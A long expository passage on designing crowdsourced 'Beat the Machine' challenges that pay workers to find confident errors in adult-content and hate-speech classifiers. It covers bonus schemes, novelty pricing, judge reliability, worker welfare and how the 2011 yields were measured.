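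In the proofreading task, Ho and colleagues found that a 5-cent bonus on top of a 50-cent base payment had no effect, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. Bonuses made no clear difference when people transcribed handwriting or speech, tasks in which those who spent longer did no better. Vaughan (2018) concluded in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a review of the wider research, that higher pay consistently gets more work done but that its effect on quality varies with the task. A steeper bonus will mostly reward luck if workers who search longer don't find more confident errors. An organiser can check this in a pilot that pays a fixed fee.

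*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) reports an experiment that comes closer to error hunting. Workers were randomly assigned to write questions either with no model present or with the aim of fooling one. Everyone got the same base pay, and those trying to fool a model earned 15 cents more for each question it answered wrongly. Only they could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of working with a model. The bonus was also the same however confident the model was in its wrong answer.

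None of these studies changed the payoff for confident errors while keeping the rest of the task the same. An organiser with enough workers could do this by assigning them at random to the flat, proportional or squared bonus, with the same classifier, judges and top rate. The organiser would then compare the number of confident errors found per dollar, including the cost of the judges' time. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of submissions that are confident errors would take roughly 700 submissions per group, and more if a few workers send most of them.

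## Paying for new kinds of error instead of repeats

A bonus that rises with the classifier's confidence pays as much for the fiftieth error of one type as for the first. Once a worker finds a kind of page that the classifier reliably gets wrong, her best plan is to submit more pages of that kind. Ipeirotis described this problem in his 2011 talk. His team had seen an earlier version of the problem before the challenge existed, when they paid workers simply to find example pages.

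### Guided learning and its limits

In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) called that earlier task guided learning. People use a search engine and their own knowledge to look for examples of a class, instead of labelling pages that software has picked for them. Attenberg and Provost did the work at AdSafe, where an objectionable class might make up anything from one page in 10,000 to one in 10 million. At such rates, software that picks pages for labelling finds almost no examples of the rare class. Searchers found several hundred, at only about twice the cost per page of ordinary labels.

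Attenberg and Provost compared the two approaches on six text collections. Classifiers trained on equal numbers of examples from each class improved much faster than those trained by uncertainty sampling. On a collection of newsgroup posts, searching for examples improved the classifier as much per dollar as labelling did, even when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one.

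These experiments, however, simulated the searchers with a program that drew examples of each class at random from data that already had labels. A random draw includes unusual members of a class in proportion to their number, whereas a person with a search engine may start with whatever comes to mind first. Attenberg and Provost acknowledged this as a major limitation and thought it could have biased the results in either direction.

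Live workers soon submitted similar pages and the classifier stopped improving, because every acceptable example earned the same. Attenberg and Provost had already suggested steering searchers away from pages that the classifier recognises and towards parts of the class missing from its training data. Beat the Machine does roughly this, because a page that the classifier labels correctly earns little or nothing. But once workers find one kind of page that the classifier gets wrong, the payment gives them no reason to look for another.

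### Why workers keep probing one hole

In the talk, the hole was adult pages in several languages. Suppose a worker discovers that the classifier calls Finnish adult pages benign with almost full confidence. If nine in ten of her Finnish pages succeed and the top bonus is 50 cents, she averages 45 cents a try. If she looked for a type of error that nobody had found, she might succeed one time in ten and average 5 cents a try. (These success rates are invented.) A steeper bonus for confidence would not change her choice, because the classifier is equally confident in both cases.

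Some repeats are worth paying for, because one Finnish page could be a fluke, while several would show that the language is the cause and whether the classifier misses all Finnish adult pages or only short ones. Bansal and Weld argue that errors spread across a blind spot describe it better than the same number clustered together. But the firm learns almost nothing from the fiftieth Finnish page, and it still pays a bonus and uses a judge's time.

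### The three-level reward

Ipeirotis proposed paying workers according to what the organiser already knew. A worker gets a high reward for finding a confident error that the organiser did not expect, and a medium reward for one on a type of page where the organiser already knew the classifier fails. The reward is low if the classifier was unsure.

The order of the payments reflects what each error is worth to the firm. Once the firm knows that the classifier fails on Finnish adult pages, it can send Finnish pages to a reviewer, much as it does with low-confidence pages. Until then, the adult pages still pass as benign, which may be why workers earn more for a known type of error than for a near miss.

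Ipeirotis did not give the payment amounts or report whether the scheme changed what workers submitted. The 2011 paper by Attenberg and colleagues describes a bonus based only on the classifier's confidence, not on novelty. Han and colleagues, summarising the longer journal article that followed in 2015, also describe a reward proportional to the size of the classifier's failure. The three-level reward is a reasonable design, but these sources report no test of it.

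As with near misses and confident errors, the harder search has to pay enough more to make up for its lower success rate. The ratio of the medium reward M to the high reward H must therefore be smaller than the success rate on new types divided by the rate on known ones. With the rates from the Finnish example, that limit is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, so if H is 50 cents, M must stay below 5.6 cents. A medium reward of 25 cents would still earn a worker 22.5 cents a try from Finnish pages, compared with 5 cents a try from new types. The medium reward therefore has to be close to a token payment, and the low reward has to be smaller still for Ipeirotis's order to hold.

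### Putting a price on a repeat

Before a judge has seen the page, the organiser also has to decide what counts as known. Ipeirotis's slides give no method for this. A second model could learn from verified errors and estimate how likely the classifier is to be wrong about a new page.

There is some evidence that a model can learn such patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained one only on errors that workers had found, to distinguish offensive pages the classifier had missed from benign pages it had wrongly flagged. The model did this fairly well in cross-validation, so the errors followed some pattern. Setting prices is harder because the second model has to separate errors from correct labels. For example, the classifier labels both a Finnish adult page and a Finnish news page "benign", but only the first label is wrong. Workers' rejected claims help because they supply pages that the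 classifier got right.

If r is the second model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the classifier is wrong about a page, the bonus for a verified confident error could be

b = M + (H − M) × (1 − r).

The table shows how this might work when H is 50 cents, M is 2 cents and the organiser retrains the second model after each verified error. The example uses invented estimates and does not describe the 2011 system. The classifier labels every page in the table benign with almost full confidence.

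| Order | Page submitted | r before submission | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finnish adult page | 4% | 48¢ |
| 2 | Finnish adult page | 30% | 36¢ |
| 3 | Finnish adult page | 55% | 24¢ |
| 4 | Finnish adult page | 75% | 14¢ |
| 5 | Finnish adult page | 88% | 8¢ |
| 6 | Finnish adult page | 95% | 4¢ |
| 7 | Hungarian adult page | 45% | 28¢ |
| 8 | Adult page with all its text inside images | 5% | 48¢ |

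If nine in ten tries succeed, a worker can expect to earn about 7 cents for trying a fifth Finnish page and about 4 cents for a sixth. Looking for a new type of error earns about 5 cents a try, so a worker who knows these rates stops after five Finnish pages. She earns $1.29 for the five, compared with $2.50 under a flat 50-cent bonus. The Hungarian page earns a medium-sized bonus because the second model has partly learned that the classifier often misclassifies pages in foreign languages.

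The second model will be unreliable while it has only one or two errors to learn from. Until it improves, the organiser can replace r with the page's similarity to the closest verified error, which works from the first error onwards. Bansal and Weld use the same idea to score a whole set of errors. In their coverage-based measure, each error accounts for the inputs close to it, so a second error nearby adds little, and errors in regions with many inputs count for more.

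A worker could send forty Finnish pages before a judge confirms the first, so the software should set each page's price by order of submission and settle payment when the verdict arrives. The scheme may also be unfair, because someone who discovers the classifier's weakness on Finnish pages a day later gets 4 cents for work that earned another person 48. Showing workers the price beside the classifier's label before they submit a page at least lets them spend their time elsewhere.

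A more serious weakness is that paying for novelty makes the judges' mistakes more expensive, as a steep confidence bonus does. For an ordinary recipe page r is close to zero, so a worker whose false claim gets past the judge collects nearly the full 50 cents. An organiser can limit the damage by having a second judge check every claim that would earn the high reward, and there should be fairly few of these if the scheme is working.

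### Giving each worker a rule to break

The organiser can change where workers look for errors instead of changing the price. In Contradict the Machine, Vandenhof and Law do this by giving each worker a rule and asking for an example that contradicts it.

The rules come from a decision-tree algorithm, which searches for short descriptions that separate the inputs the classifier confidently assigns to the critical class from all other inputs. Each rule lists features that a text has or lacks. If the critical class is positive film reviews, one rule might cover reviews that contain "best" but not "bad". Vandenhof and Law limit the length of the rules so that workers can read them, and keep the rules from overlapping so that each text fits at most one.

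The worker then sees one text that the classifier confidently called positive, along with the rule that covers it. She has three possible actions:

- Identify: the review is really negative, so she confirms that the classifier got it wrong.
- Modify: the review is positive, so she edits it until it is negative but still fits the rule.
- Reject: the review is positive and she can't think of an edit that works.

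"The best thing about this film is that it ends" would be an acceptable modification because it contains "best", avoids "bad" and is clearly negative. The screen shows whether the new text still satisfies the rule. The rule only approximates the classifier, so the edit counts as a discovery only if the classifier also labels the new text positive with high confidence.

Vandenhof and Law give each discovery a value of 1 and subtract a fixed cost for the worker's action:

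u(q) = disc(q) − cost(q),

where disc(q) is 1 if query q led to a confident error and 0 otherwise. The software tries to present the rule with the highest expected utility, which depends on three rates. Let a be the share of texts under the rule that are already errors, g the share of the remaining texts on which workers give up, and f the share of edited texts that fool the classifier. With costs c_i, c_m and c_r for identifying, modifying and rejecting, the definitions imply an expected utility of

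U = a(1 − c_i) + (1 − a) × [(1 − g)(f − c_m) − g × c_r].

In an invented example, two rules both have a at 5%, with costs of 0.1 for identifying or rejecting and 0.2 for modifying. Under the first rule, workers give up on 20% of texts and 40% of their edits fool the classifier, so U is about 0.18. Under the second, workers give up on half of the texts, but 70% of their edits fool the classifier, so U is about 0.24. The second rule is therefore the better one to show workers, even though they give up more often.

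The software has to learn these rates from the workers' answers. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown odds. For each rule, the software keeps a range of plausible values for the chance that a text is already an error and another for the chance that an edit succeeds. Before each query, it draws a random value from each range and shows the rule that comes out best, a method called Thompson sampling. A rule with few answers has wide ranges and sometimes comes out best, so the software keeps trying it until the evidence is clearer.

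### How well the rules worked

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on Mechanical Turk with film reviews, food reviews and text messages. The baseline was an algorithm by Lakkaraju and colleagues that groups similar inputs and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the groups. Its score is one unit for each confident error found, minus the cost of the labels.

| Texts | Size of dataset | Gain in utility over the baseline |
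|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 10,000 | 67.5% |
| Food reviews, low or high rating | 500,000 | 32.1% |
| Text messages, spam or not | 5,000 | 68.5% |

The gains are in utility, which reflects both the number of errors found and their cost, so a 67.5% gain doesn't mean that workers found 67.5% more errors. Workers in Contradict the Machine could also write new texts that the classifier gets wrong, which the baseline cannot do. Existing texts and texts written by workers each supplied a substantial share of the errors, and the researchers see this as the main merit of combining people with an algorithm.

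The errors were partly artificial. To make sure there were enough to find, Vandenhof and Law grouped the training data into clusters and discarded one, chosen arbitrarily, so the classifier never saw a whole family of similar texts. They also balanced the classes. The missing cluster should favor methods that look for regions full of errors. Those methods would have more trouble with a classifier whose confident errors were in small, scattered regions. Han and colleagues raise a related objection, that algorithms searching only the most promising groups can miss errors outside them.

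In one variant of the method, software picked the rule at random instead of using the bandit, and this made no large difference to utility. An organiser can probably leave the bandit out, at least in a small challenge.

In the second, workers saw no rule. They did far worse on the food reviews and text messages but not on the film reviews. Vandenhof and Law attribute the exception to the low precision of the film-review rules, 60.7%. Precision here is presumably the share of texts fitting a rule that the classifier confidently assigns to the critical class. If so, about four in ten texts that fit a film-review rule would not get a confident "positive", and a worker could follow the instructions perfectly without beating the classifier.

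An organiser can check this before paying anyone, without human labels. The organiser takes a large batch of unlabelled texts, finds those that fit each rule and counts how many the classifier confidently assigns to the critical class.

The check matters more now than it did in 2019. Vandenhof and Law used logistic regression on word counts, which adds up a weight for each word, so lists of present and absent words describe it well. Such lists may describe a language model poorly, because its output can depend on word order and context. But the 2026 tests by Lek and colleagues suggest that single phrases still dominate some guard models' output, so the lists could capture part of their behaviour.

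Contradict the Machine also does less about repeats than it may seem to. Every discovery is worth 1, whether it is the first under a rule or the fiftieth, so the bandit tends to return to the rule that has been most successful, just as a worker returns to her Finnish pages. Bansal and Weld found the same tendency in algorithms like that of Lakkaraju and colleagues. In an image-recognition test, most of the first five errors chosen by an ideal bandit showed mackerel tabbies near a cage. Picking rules at random spreads the workers across the whole set. It reduced utility only slightly in Vandenhof and Law's test, so it is the better default for an organiser who wants variety, although they compared utility and not the number of error types.

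For the advertisers' classifier, the critical class is "benign", and a rule for it would mostly list words that a page lacks. A worker might have to find hate speech on a page that mentions football and contains none of the common slurs. Having workers search for real pages that fit a rule, instead of writing them, keeps the task close to the original challenge and still directs different workers to different kinds of pages. The organiser should reserve part of the budget for unrestricted search, to reach pages that no rule describes.

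### Filters, caps and bonuses for common errors

There are also simpler ways to limit repeats. The table compares what a worker could earn for 90 verified Finnish adult pages, with a top bonus of 50 cents.

| Control | Paid for 90 pages | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45 | None needed |
| Refuse addresses already submitted | $45 | Send a different page each time |
| Pay each worker for at most 10 errors | $5 | Open more accounts |
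| Lower the bonus as a second model learns the type | $3 to $5 | Make old errors look new |

Refusing repeated addresses is still worth doing, because it is easy and stops several people from claiming the same page. More than a fifth of the valid entries in Google's image challenge were duplicates. But a worker with a long list of Finnish sites can still submit each one, so the filter also has to compare content.

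Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018) used a filter of this kind in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*. They gave workers sentences that stated a fact about a person, such as where he died, and paid 10 cents for a small edit that made the sentence no longer state that fact. To get more varied edits, they showed workers a list of "taboo" words, which workers had already added to sentences more than 20 times. They left stop words, the very common words that text software often ignores, off the list. Many standard lists of stop words include "not", so the easiest edit, changing "he died" to "he did not die", may never have become taboo. They don't report whether the list made the edits more varied.

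Workers can get around a list of banned words with a synonym or a misspelling. The list also blocks some honest submissions, because two pages can share a slur and fool the classifier for different reasons. Comparing whole texts is harder to get around, but a worker can run an old page through a translation program or surround it with paragraphs of unrelated text. If the challenge accepts any web address, she can put the altered page online herself. The organiser can reject pages that went up after the challenge opened, but this also excludes some of the newest real abuse.

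A cap on the number of paid errors per worker keeps one person from using up the budget, but it treats workers who repeat one type of error the same as those who find many. A worker who reaches the limit with ten Finnish pages has no reason to look for anything else, and one who has found ten different types has to stop just after showing she is good at it. A cap for each error type is better because it sends workers on to other types, but a judge or a model then has to sort errors into types as they arrive. Workers can evade either cap by using several accounts. Sharing the cap for each type among all workers prevents this, but it lets one quick person claim the whole allowance.

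Paying only for novelty can also encourage the wrong discoveries, because workers may earn the most by finding rare errors. If a firm screens a billion pages a day, an error type found on one page in 100,000 affects 10,000 of them, while a type found on one page in 100 million affects 10. Both earn the same high reward when they are new. Ipeirotis planned to raise the reward for errors that turn out to be common on the web. His team would estimate how common they are by "query by document", which presumably means using the misclassified page as a search query to find similar pages. He listed this as further work and gave no results.

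Workers can influence this measure as well. A page full of everyday words will match far more pages than one with unusual vocabulary, and someone who runs a network of near-identical sites can make her own error look widespread. The organiser therefore has to draw a sample of the matches, have judges label it, and multiply the total number of matches by the share of the sample that are real errors. If a query returns 50,000 pages and judges find 4 errors in a sample of 20, the estimate is 10,000 affected pages, with a wide margin of error.

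Paying more for common errors also conflicts with paying for new ones, because the common types are usually the easiest to find and the first to become known. A bonus based only on how common an error is would lead workers back to the Finnish pages, so the organiser would have to multiply it by the novelty factor, 1 − r. Some rare errors are still worth a high payment because, as Attenberg and colleagues point out, a single page can damage the public image of a company that advertises on it.

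Estimating how common an error is also takes time, and slow verdicts were already a problem for workers in the first version of the 2011 task. An organiser could pay the confidence and novelty bonus as soon as a judge confirms the error, then add a top-up for common errors at the end of the round. By then the judges have labelled the samples, and workers can no longer tailor their submissions to the measure.

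## Checking submissions and protecting workers

Every payoff scheme depends on a judge's decision about the true label, so the judge must not profit from the bonus. Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and judges elsewhere, to avoid what they call "issues of gaming". If both had come from the same marketplace, someone with two accounts could have submitted a page from one and approved it from the other. For the live system, they hired freelancers through oDesk (now Upwork) and trained them as judges. Student interns judged the pages in the experiments.

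Judges can also be biased without committing fraud. A judge paid per accepted claim will accept too many. The classifier's own developers may accept too few, because each rejection saves the firm a bonus and makes their model look better. An outsider paid a flat rate has neither motive.

The judge should answer a simple question, such as whether the page contains hate speech, without seeing the worker's claim. In the task for missed hate speech, every worker makes the same claim, so the organiser has to mix in other pages to stop the judge from guessing it. The judge should also see a copy of the page saved when the worker submitted it. Otherwise, a worker who controls a site could add hate speech after the classifier had scored the page.

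### What random submissions cost

The random addresses that some of the 2011 workers submitted as errors can pay even against an accurate classifier, because judges make mistakes.

Suppose a worker submits 1,000 random pages and the classifier is wrong on 10 of them. A judge who errs 5% of the time confirms 9.5 of the 10 real errors on average, but also accepts 49.5 of the 990 false claims. The organiser pays for 59 pages, and the classifier was right on 84% of them. At close to 50 cents each, the worker earns nearly $30 for addresses that a simple program could produce.

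In general, if w is the share of submissions on which the classifier is really wrong and e is the judge's error rate, the false share of the confirmed errors is

(1 − w)e / ((1 − w)e + w(1 − e)).

Judges' mistakes distort the results much less when workers submit honestly. In the 2011 hate-speech trial, 27% of submissions counted as classifier errors. If the judges had been wrong 5% of the time, about 14% of those confirmed errors would have been false.

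Under the formula, the false share rises as the classifier becomes more accurate, reaching 98% if the classifier is wrong on only one random page in 1,000. A better classifier makes honest searching harder but leaves the income from random submissions almost unchanged, since that income comes from the judge's errors. A more accurate classifier may therefore need a more careful judge.

Adding judges helps, but the rule for combining their votes matters more than the number of judges. The table uses the same 1,000 pages and an assumed error rate of 5% for each judge, with errors independent between judges.

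| Rule | Pages read | Real errors confirmed | False claims confirmed | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 1,000 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Majority of three | 2,095 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 42% |
| Two judges must both confirm | 1,059 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Three judges must all confirm | 1,071 | 8.6 | 0.1 | 1% |

Under the majority rule, a third judge reads a page only if the first two disagree. Under the last two rules, a page goes to another judge only if every earlier judge has confirmed it, which is why these rules cost so little. They also reject more honest work. When three judges must all agree, workers earn nothing for 14% of the real errors they submit.

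Advice on labelling training data can mislead when applied to checking submissions. Ipeirotis's rule of thumb for training data is that one label per item is enough when labellers are at least 85% accurate. In this example, 95% of the errors accepted by a single judge with 85% accuracy would be false. Even a judge who is right 99% of the time would accept one false error for every real one.

His blog post *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011) lists how many people it takes to reach 99% accuracy by majority vote: three who are each 95% accurate, five at 90%, or thirteen at 80%. An earlier post on the blog calculates that when two people who are each 90% accurate agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. That figure is correct across all the pages, but nearly all of those agreements are on pages the classifier labelled correctly. When two such people agree that the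 classifier mislabelled a randomly chosen page, they are right only 45% of the time.

All these figures assume that judges make mistakes independently. But judges who don't know a coded insult will all miss it, and those who can't recognise satire will all accept it as abuse. Chatbots are a newer source of shared mistakes. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete their tasks. If three judges paste a page into the same chatbot, the organiser pays all three for one opinion. If the classifier was built on a similar model, that opinion may repeat the classifier's error.

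### Measuring the judges

Algorithms that search a test set for confident errors often assume that the labels they check against are correct. Lakkaraju and colleagues, for example, take the true label from an "oracle". An organiser who relies on human judges has to estimate how often each judge is wrong.

In his 2011 talk, Ipeirotis described a method for this that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It needs several people to label the same pages, and it works as follows:

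1. Take the majority vote on each page as its provisional label.
2. Compare each person's labels with the provisional ones, and estimate how often that person gives each label to pages of each class.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to people with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The table of rates from step 2 is called a confusion matrix. In the talk's example, people sorted websites into general audience, parental guidance, restricted and porn. One worker labelled more than 99% of the porn sites, and almost every other site, as general audience. Comparing this worker's labels with those of nine others revealed the problem.

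An organiser who judged workers by a simple error rate could dismiss a careful worker and keep a spammer. If 85% of sites are suitable for a general audience and the rest are porn, a spammer who labels every site "general audience" without looking is wrong 15% of the time, while a careful worker who gets 80% of each class right is wrong 20% of the time.

Ipeirotis's solution is to look at what a label reveals about the page. AdSafe's chief executive, a strict rater, had an error rate of 73%, but his mistakes were consistent. Whenever he said "parental guidance", the site was really for a general audience, so the organiser can change the label to "general audience". The spammer's labels can't be corrected this way because they are the same for every site.

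The method turns each label into a set of odds. Suppose a judge's "general audience" means a 99% chance of that class and a 1% chance of another. Someone who guessed the class according to these odds would be wrong with probability 1 − (0.99² + 0.01²), or about 2%. This is the label's expected cost. Ipeirotis defines a judge's quality as

1 − (judge's expected cost / spammer's expected cost).

The next table applies this formula to the class shares and error rates in his talk. The executive's row uses the four-step scale, with 5% of sites in each class other than general audience.

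| Judge | Error rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every site "general audience" | 15% | 0% |
| Gets 80% of each class right | 20% | 22% |
| Strict but consistent executive | 73% | 81% |

Overall accuracy can be misleading when assessing the judges who check submissions in a Beat the Machine challenge. If only 10 of 1,000 submissions are real errors, a judge who rejects everything unread is right 99% of the time, while one who reads carefully and errs on 5% is right 95% of the time. The organiser therefore needs to measure both the share of real errors each judge confirms and the share of false claims each judge accepts.

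Ten real errors are too few to estimate how often a judge misses one, so it helps to add pages whose labels are already certain, including plenty of real hate speech. With 400 harmless pages, the organiser can measure a 5% rate of false acceptance to within about two percentage points. The Dawid and Skene method starts from the majority vote, so it can settle on the wrong labels if most judges share a mistake. The pages with known labels also guard against this.

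Scores can upset the people who receive them. Ipeirotis described one worker who answered with abuse and another who asked what was wrong with a score of 92%. His team tried a less direct approach, in which the system slowed careless workers down with delays, images that failed to load and false error pages, and gave careful workers faster results and more variety. Many spammers left and 15% began to do good work, but automated programs carried on unaffected. This approach depends on misleading workers, and it would punish honest workers whom the system had misjudged.

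### When judges disagree about hate speech

The calculations so far assume that each page has an undisputed true label, but hate speech often doesn't have one. A newspaper may quote a slur to condemn it, members of a group may use an old insult among themselves, and readers may disagree about whether a joke is hateful or harmless.

A bonus draws workers towards pages whose correct label is disputed. Suppose a worker knows where to find pages that the classifier confidently calls benign and that half of all judges would call hate speech. With one judge and a 50-cent bonus, each page earns her 25 cents on average. Looking for undisputed errors earns her 5 cents a try if one try in ten succeeds. Even if three judges must all confirm the error, each disputed page still earns about 6 cents. She isn't cheating, and she may sincerely believe that every page is hateful, but the firm pays for arguable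 cases instead of clear errors.

The best protection is a written policy given to both workers and judges before the round opens. It should include examples of quotation, satire and reclaimed slurs, with the correct label for each. Judges then name the rule behind each decision, which makes it easier to tell a careless verdict from a gap in the policy. When workers submit a new kind of disputed page, the organiser can pay for the first one, decide how to label it and publish the ruling for later submissions. Similar pages then have a definite label, so workers can no longer submit them for an even chance of earning 50 cents.

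The organiser should keep pages on which judges disagreed in a separate file, to show how the classifier treats them without counting them as confident errors. Paritosh argues that evaluation sets contain too few ambiguous examples from real life, which makes it harder to test a model reliably. If judges are evenly divided on a page and the classifier is 99% confident in its label, that confidence is too high whichever label the firm prefers.

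Another approach is to define the true label as the combined opinion of a group. *Ex Machina* (2017), a study of personal attacks in comments on English Wikipedia, collected more than 100,000 human-labelled comments and measured a classifier by how many crowd workers' combined judgement it could match. An organiser can use this measure to check the judges. If a classifier does as well as three workers together, one worker's disagreement with it is weak evidence of an error, and the panel judging it has to be larger or better trained.

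### Disturbing and illegal material

Workers in a hate-speech challenge see far more abuse than they submit. If one try in ten succeeds, a worker reads about ten hateful pages for each bonus, including nine the classifier had already caught. She has to search for this material herself, on her own computer and probably at home. People from the targeted groups may be the best at recognising coded insults, but may also find the work most painful.

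An organiser can reduce the harm by describing the material plainly before anyone accepts the task and by letting workers choose which kinds to search for. Judges can work from text alone, or from images that stay blurred until clicked. Limiting daily hours helps both searchers and judges. Workers should also be able to stop at any point and keep what they have earned.

Workers may also come across illegal content, especially when they search for adult pages that the classifier has missed. In many countries it is a crime to knowingly view or keep sexual images of children, and testing a classifier may be no defence. A challenge should exclude this material and never pay for it. The instructions should tell workers to close such a page at once, take no copy and report it to a national hotline. The saved copies that protect against altered pages also put the firm at risk, so it needs legal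 advice before it stores anything automatically.

The main new international standard is the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), adopted in June by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. States that join it must take measures to prevent illness and injury arising from platform work, and must let workers leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Neither rule mentions disturbing content. A page of racist abuse would rarely count as an imminent danger, so workers need the organiser to give them a broader right to stop. The convention covers self-employed people as well as employees, according to Eurofound (2026), the European Union's agency for working conditions. But it has no effect until states ratify it and write it into national law, according to the law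 firm DLA Piper's *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* (2026).

### Pay and appeals

Workers earn almost nothing for the time they spend on failed searches. If a try takes three minutes and earns 5 cents on average, a worker makes $1 an hour, plus 4 cents in base pay. The 2011 post on Ipeirotis's blog says effective wages of $1 an hour or less were not uncommon on Mechanical Turk. It argues that good workers there could not prove their quality to a new employer, so they earned the same as bad ones. In its example, thirteen workers with 80% accuracy cost $13 an hour in total, while one with 99% accuracy costs $4 an hour, even at four times the usual wage. The same reasoning favours paying a few good judges well.

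The ILO convention guarantees at least the minimum wage only to workers in an employment relationship, and asks states to consider extending this to others, such as the self-employed. The organiser of a challenge therefore usually decides whether to pay for an hour in which a worker finds no errors. At $12 an hour plus bonuses, a worker who finds two errors an hour costs $6.50 per error, excluding the cost of the judges' time. The bonus still rewards harder searches, because the hourly wage is the same whichever kind of page a worker looks for.

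An hourly wage also attracts people who submit rubbish. The organiser can use a simple test to find and remove them, flagging anyone with two or fewer confirmed errors in 50 submissions. A worker whose claims succeed a quarter of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Honest workers are most likely to fail when their discoveries are hard to recognise. If the judges don't understand the coded insults that a worker reports and confirm only a tenth of her claims, she has an 11% chance of failing.

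*Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes how careless controls harmed workers on Mechanical Turk. Kauffman worked there full time and later became an organiser with the worker-run group Turkopticon. Employers rejected completed work in bulk, faulty algorithms suspended accounts, and security checks could ban people who shared an internet address with a relative. Someone running Beat the Machine could easily make this last mistake when trying to stop workers from opening several accounts.

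Under the ILO convention, workers can ask for a review when an automated system withholds money due to them or suspends their account, and a person must have an appropriate part in the process. It is unclear whether this covers a bonus that the worker has not yet won. Appeals are still worth offering because the strictest rule in the table rejects 14% of real errors. A worker who can explain a coded insult in two sentences may get her bonus and give the firm an error that all its judges would have missed. Limiting each worker to a few unsuccessful appeals per round keeps people from appealing every rejection.

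Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September, and many workers learned of it from each other, Kauffman reports. Organisers of new challenges will have to recruit elsewhere. Mint names Prolific, Mercor and Scale AI among the companies that now recruit people for such work. Before choosing one, an organiser should check whether it allows hateful or sexual material, how quickly it pays and who handles appeals. If the judges come from the same company as the workers, the contract should require the company to keep the two groups apart.

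## Measuring how many errors were found and how varied they are

Once judges have ruled on the submissions, the organiser can work out whether the challenge found more errors than ordinary checking would have, and how varied those errors are. The 2011 trials give better evidence on the number of errors than on their variety.

### Yields and severity in the 2011 trials

Attenberg and colleagues ran the challenge against their two classifiers and compared the results with a stratified sample of pages that students read.

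| | Adult content | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among challenge submissions | just over 25% | 27% |
| Errors among pages in the stratified sample | 16% | 9% |
| Challenge rate divided by sample rate | 1.6 | 3 |

The errors from the challenge were also more severe than those in the stratified sample, most of which were near misses. In a quarter of the challenge errors, or about one submission in fifteen, the classifier had labelled offensive content benign with 100% confidence.

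Attenberg and colleagues report a single yield for each classifier, although workers could look for either missed offensive pages or false alarms. False alarms are much easier to find, so the share of submissions that exposed missed hate speech may have been well below 27%.

Ipeirotis described a later project on financial misconduct to the NYU Center for Data Science, which suggests the method was useful outside the original trials, but he gave no figures for the errors found.

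### Three times or a hundred times

In his 2011 talk, Ipeirotis gave a much larger figure, saying that the error rate among the pages workers submitted was 10 to 100 times the "base error rate", presumably the share of ordinary pages that the classifier gets wrong. His slide also mentions stratified data, but the multiple can't be relative to the error rate on that data, because ten times 9% is 90% and the rate among submitted pages never came close to that.

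The two claims are compatible. If 27% is 10 to 100 times the base rate, the classifier was wrong on between 0.27% and 2.7% of ordinary pages. The multiple depends heavily on the comparison:

| The 27% yield compared with | Error rate there | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The stratified sample in the trial | 9% | 3 |
| Ordinary pages, as the talk implies | 0.27% to 2.7% | 10 to 100 |
| Missed hate pages in the earlier example of 20,000 random pages | 0.005% | 5,400 |

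The last row favors the challenge because it counts every error as a missed hate page. A multiple of the base rate also rises whenever the classifier improves. If the classifier's errors on ordinary pages fell by half and workers still succeeded 27% of the time, the multiple would double even though the challenge had done no better.

The stratified baseline has a different weakness. The tester can largely control its error rate by choosing which scores to sample. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives each page a probability of containing hate speech, and the tester divides these probabilities into ten equal bands. The classifier labels pages in the 40% to 50% band "benign" and is wrong about 45% of the time, while in the 0% to 10% band it is wrong about 5% of the time. If the scores are spread evenly within each band, an equal sample from all ten contains 25% errors. A sample from only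 the two middle bands contains 45%, and one from only the two outer bands contains 5%.

With the same classifier and the same number of pages, a challenge with a 27% yield could look five times better than sampling or clearly worse, depending on the number of bands, which Attenberg and colleagues don't report. It is fairer to compare the number of confident errors each method finds for the same money, with the confidence threshold fixed in advance.

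### What the yields leave out

The yield is the percentage of submissions that are real errors, so it leaves out addresses that workers try but don't submit. If a worker enters ten addresses, drops six that the classifier has labelled correctly and submits four, one of which is a real error, her yield is 25%, but only 10% of her tries succeeded. An organiser can use the yield to plan the judges' workload, but has to log every address workers enter to estimate their hourly earnings.

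Attenberg and colleagues also don't report how many pages they checked. The gap on hate speech is wide enough to pass the usual 5% significance test with about 35 pages in each group, while the gap on adult content would need about 150.

Even a large number of submissions can contain little information if a few workers sent most of them. Submissions from one worker tend to succeed or fail together, because she keeps returning to the kind of page that has worked before. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in success that comes from differences between workers. If each worker sends m submissions, n submissions are worth only

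n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 workers, 50 submissions each and a ρ of 0.2 (all invented), 1,000 submissions are worth about 93. The gap on adult content would then narrowly fail the significance test, even against a stratified sample of 1,000 pages.

dblp's *Journal of Data and Information Quality, Volume 6*, a page in a bibliography of computer science, lists the longer journal article on the method, published in March 2015 and 17 pages long. Where the two publications differ, the later one should take precedence over the percentages from the workshop paper.

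Mechanical Turk workers chose the challenge's pages, while software drew the sample at random. Student interns judged the challenge's pages and students read the sample, but it is unclear whether the same students did both or knew where a page came from.

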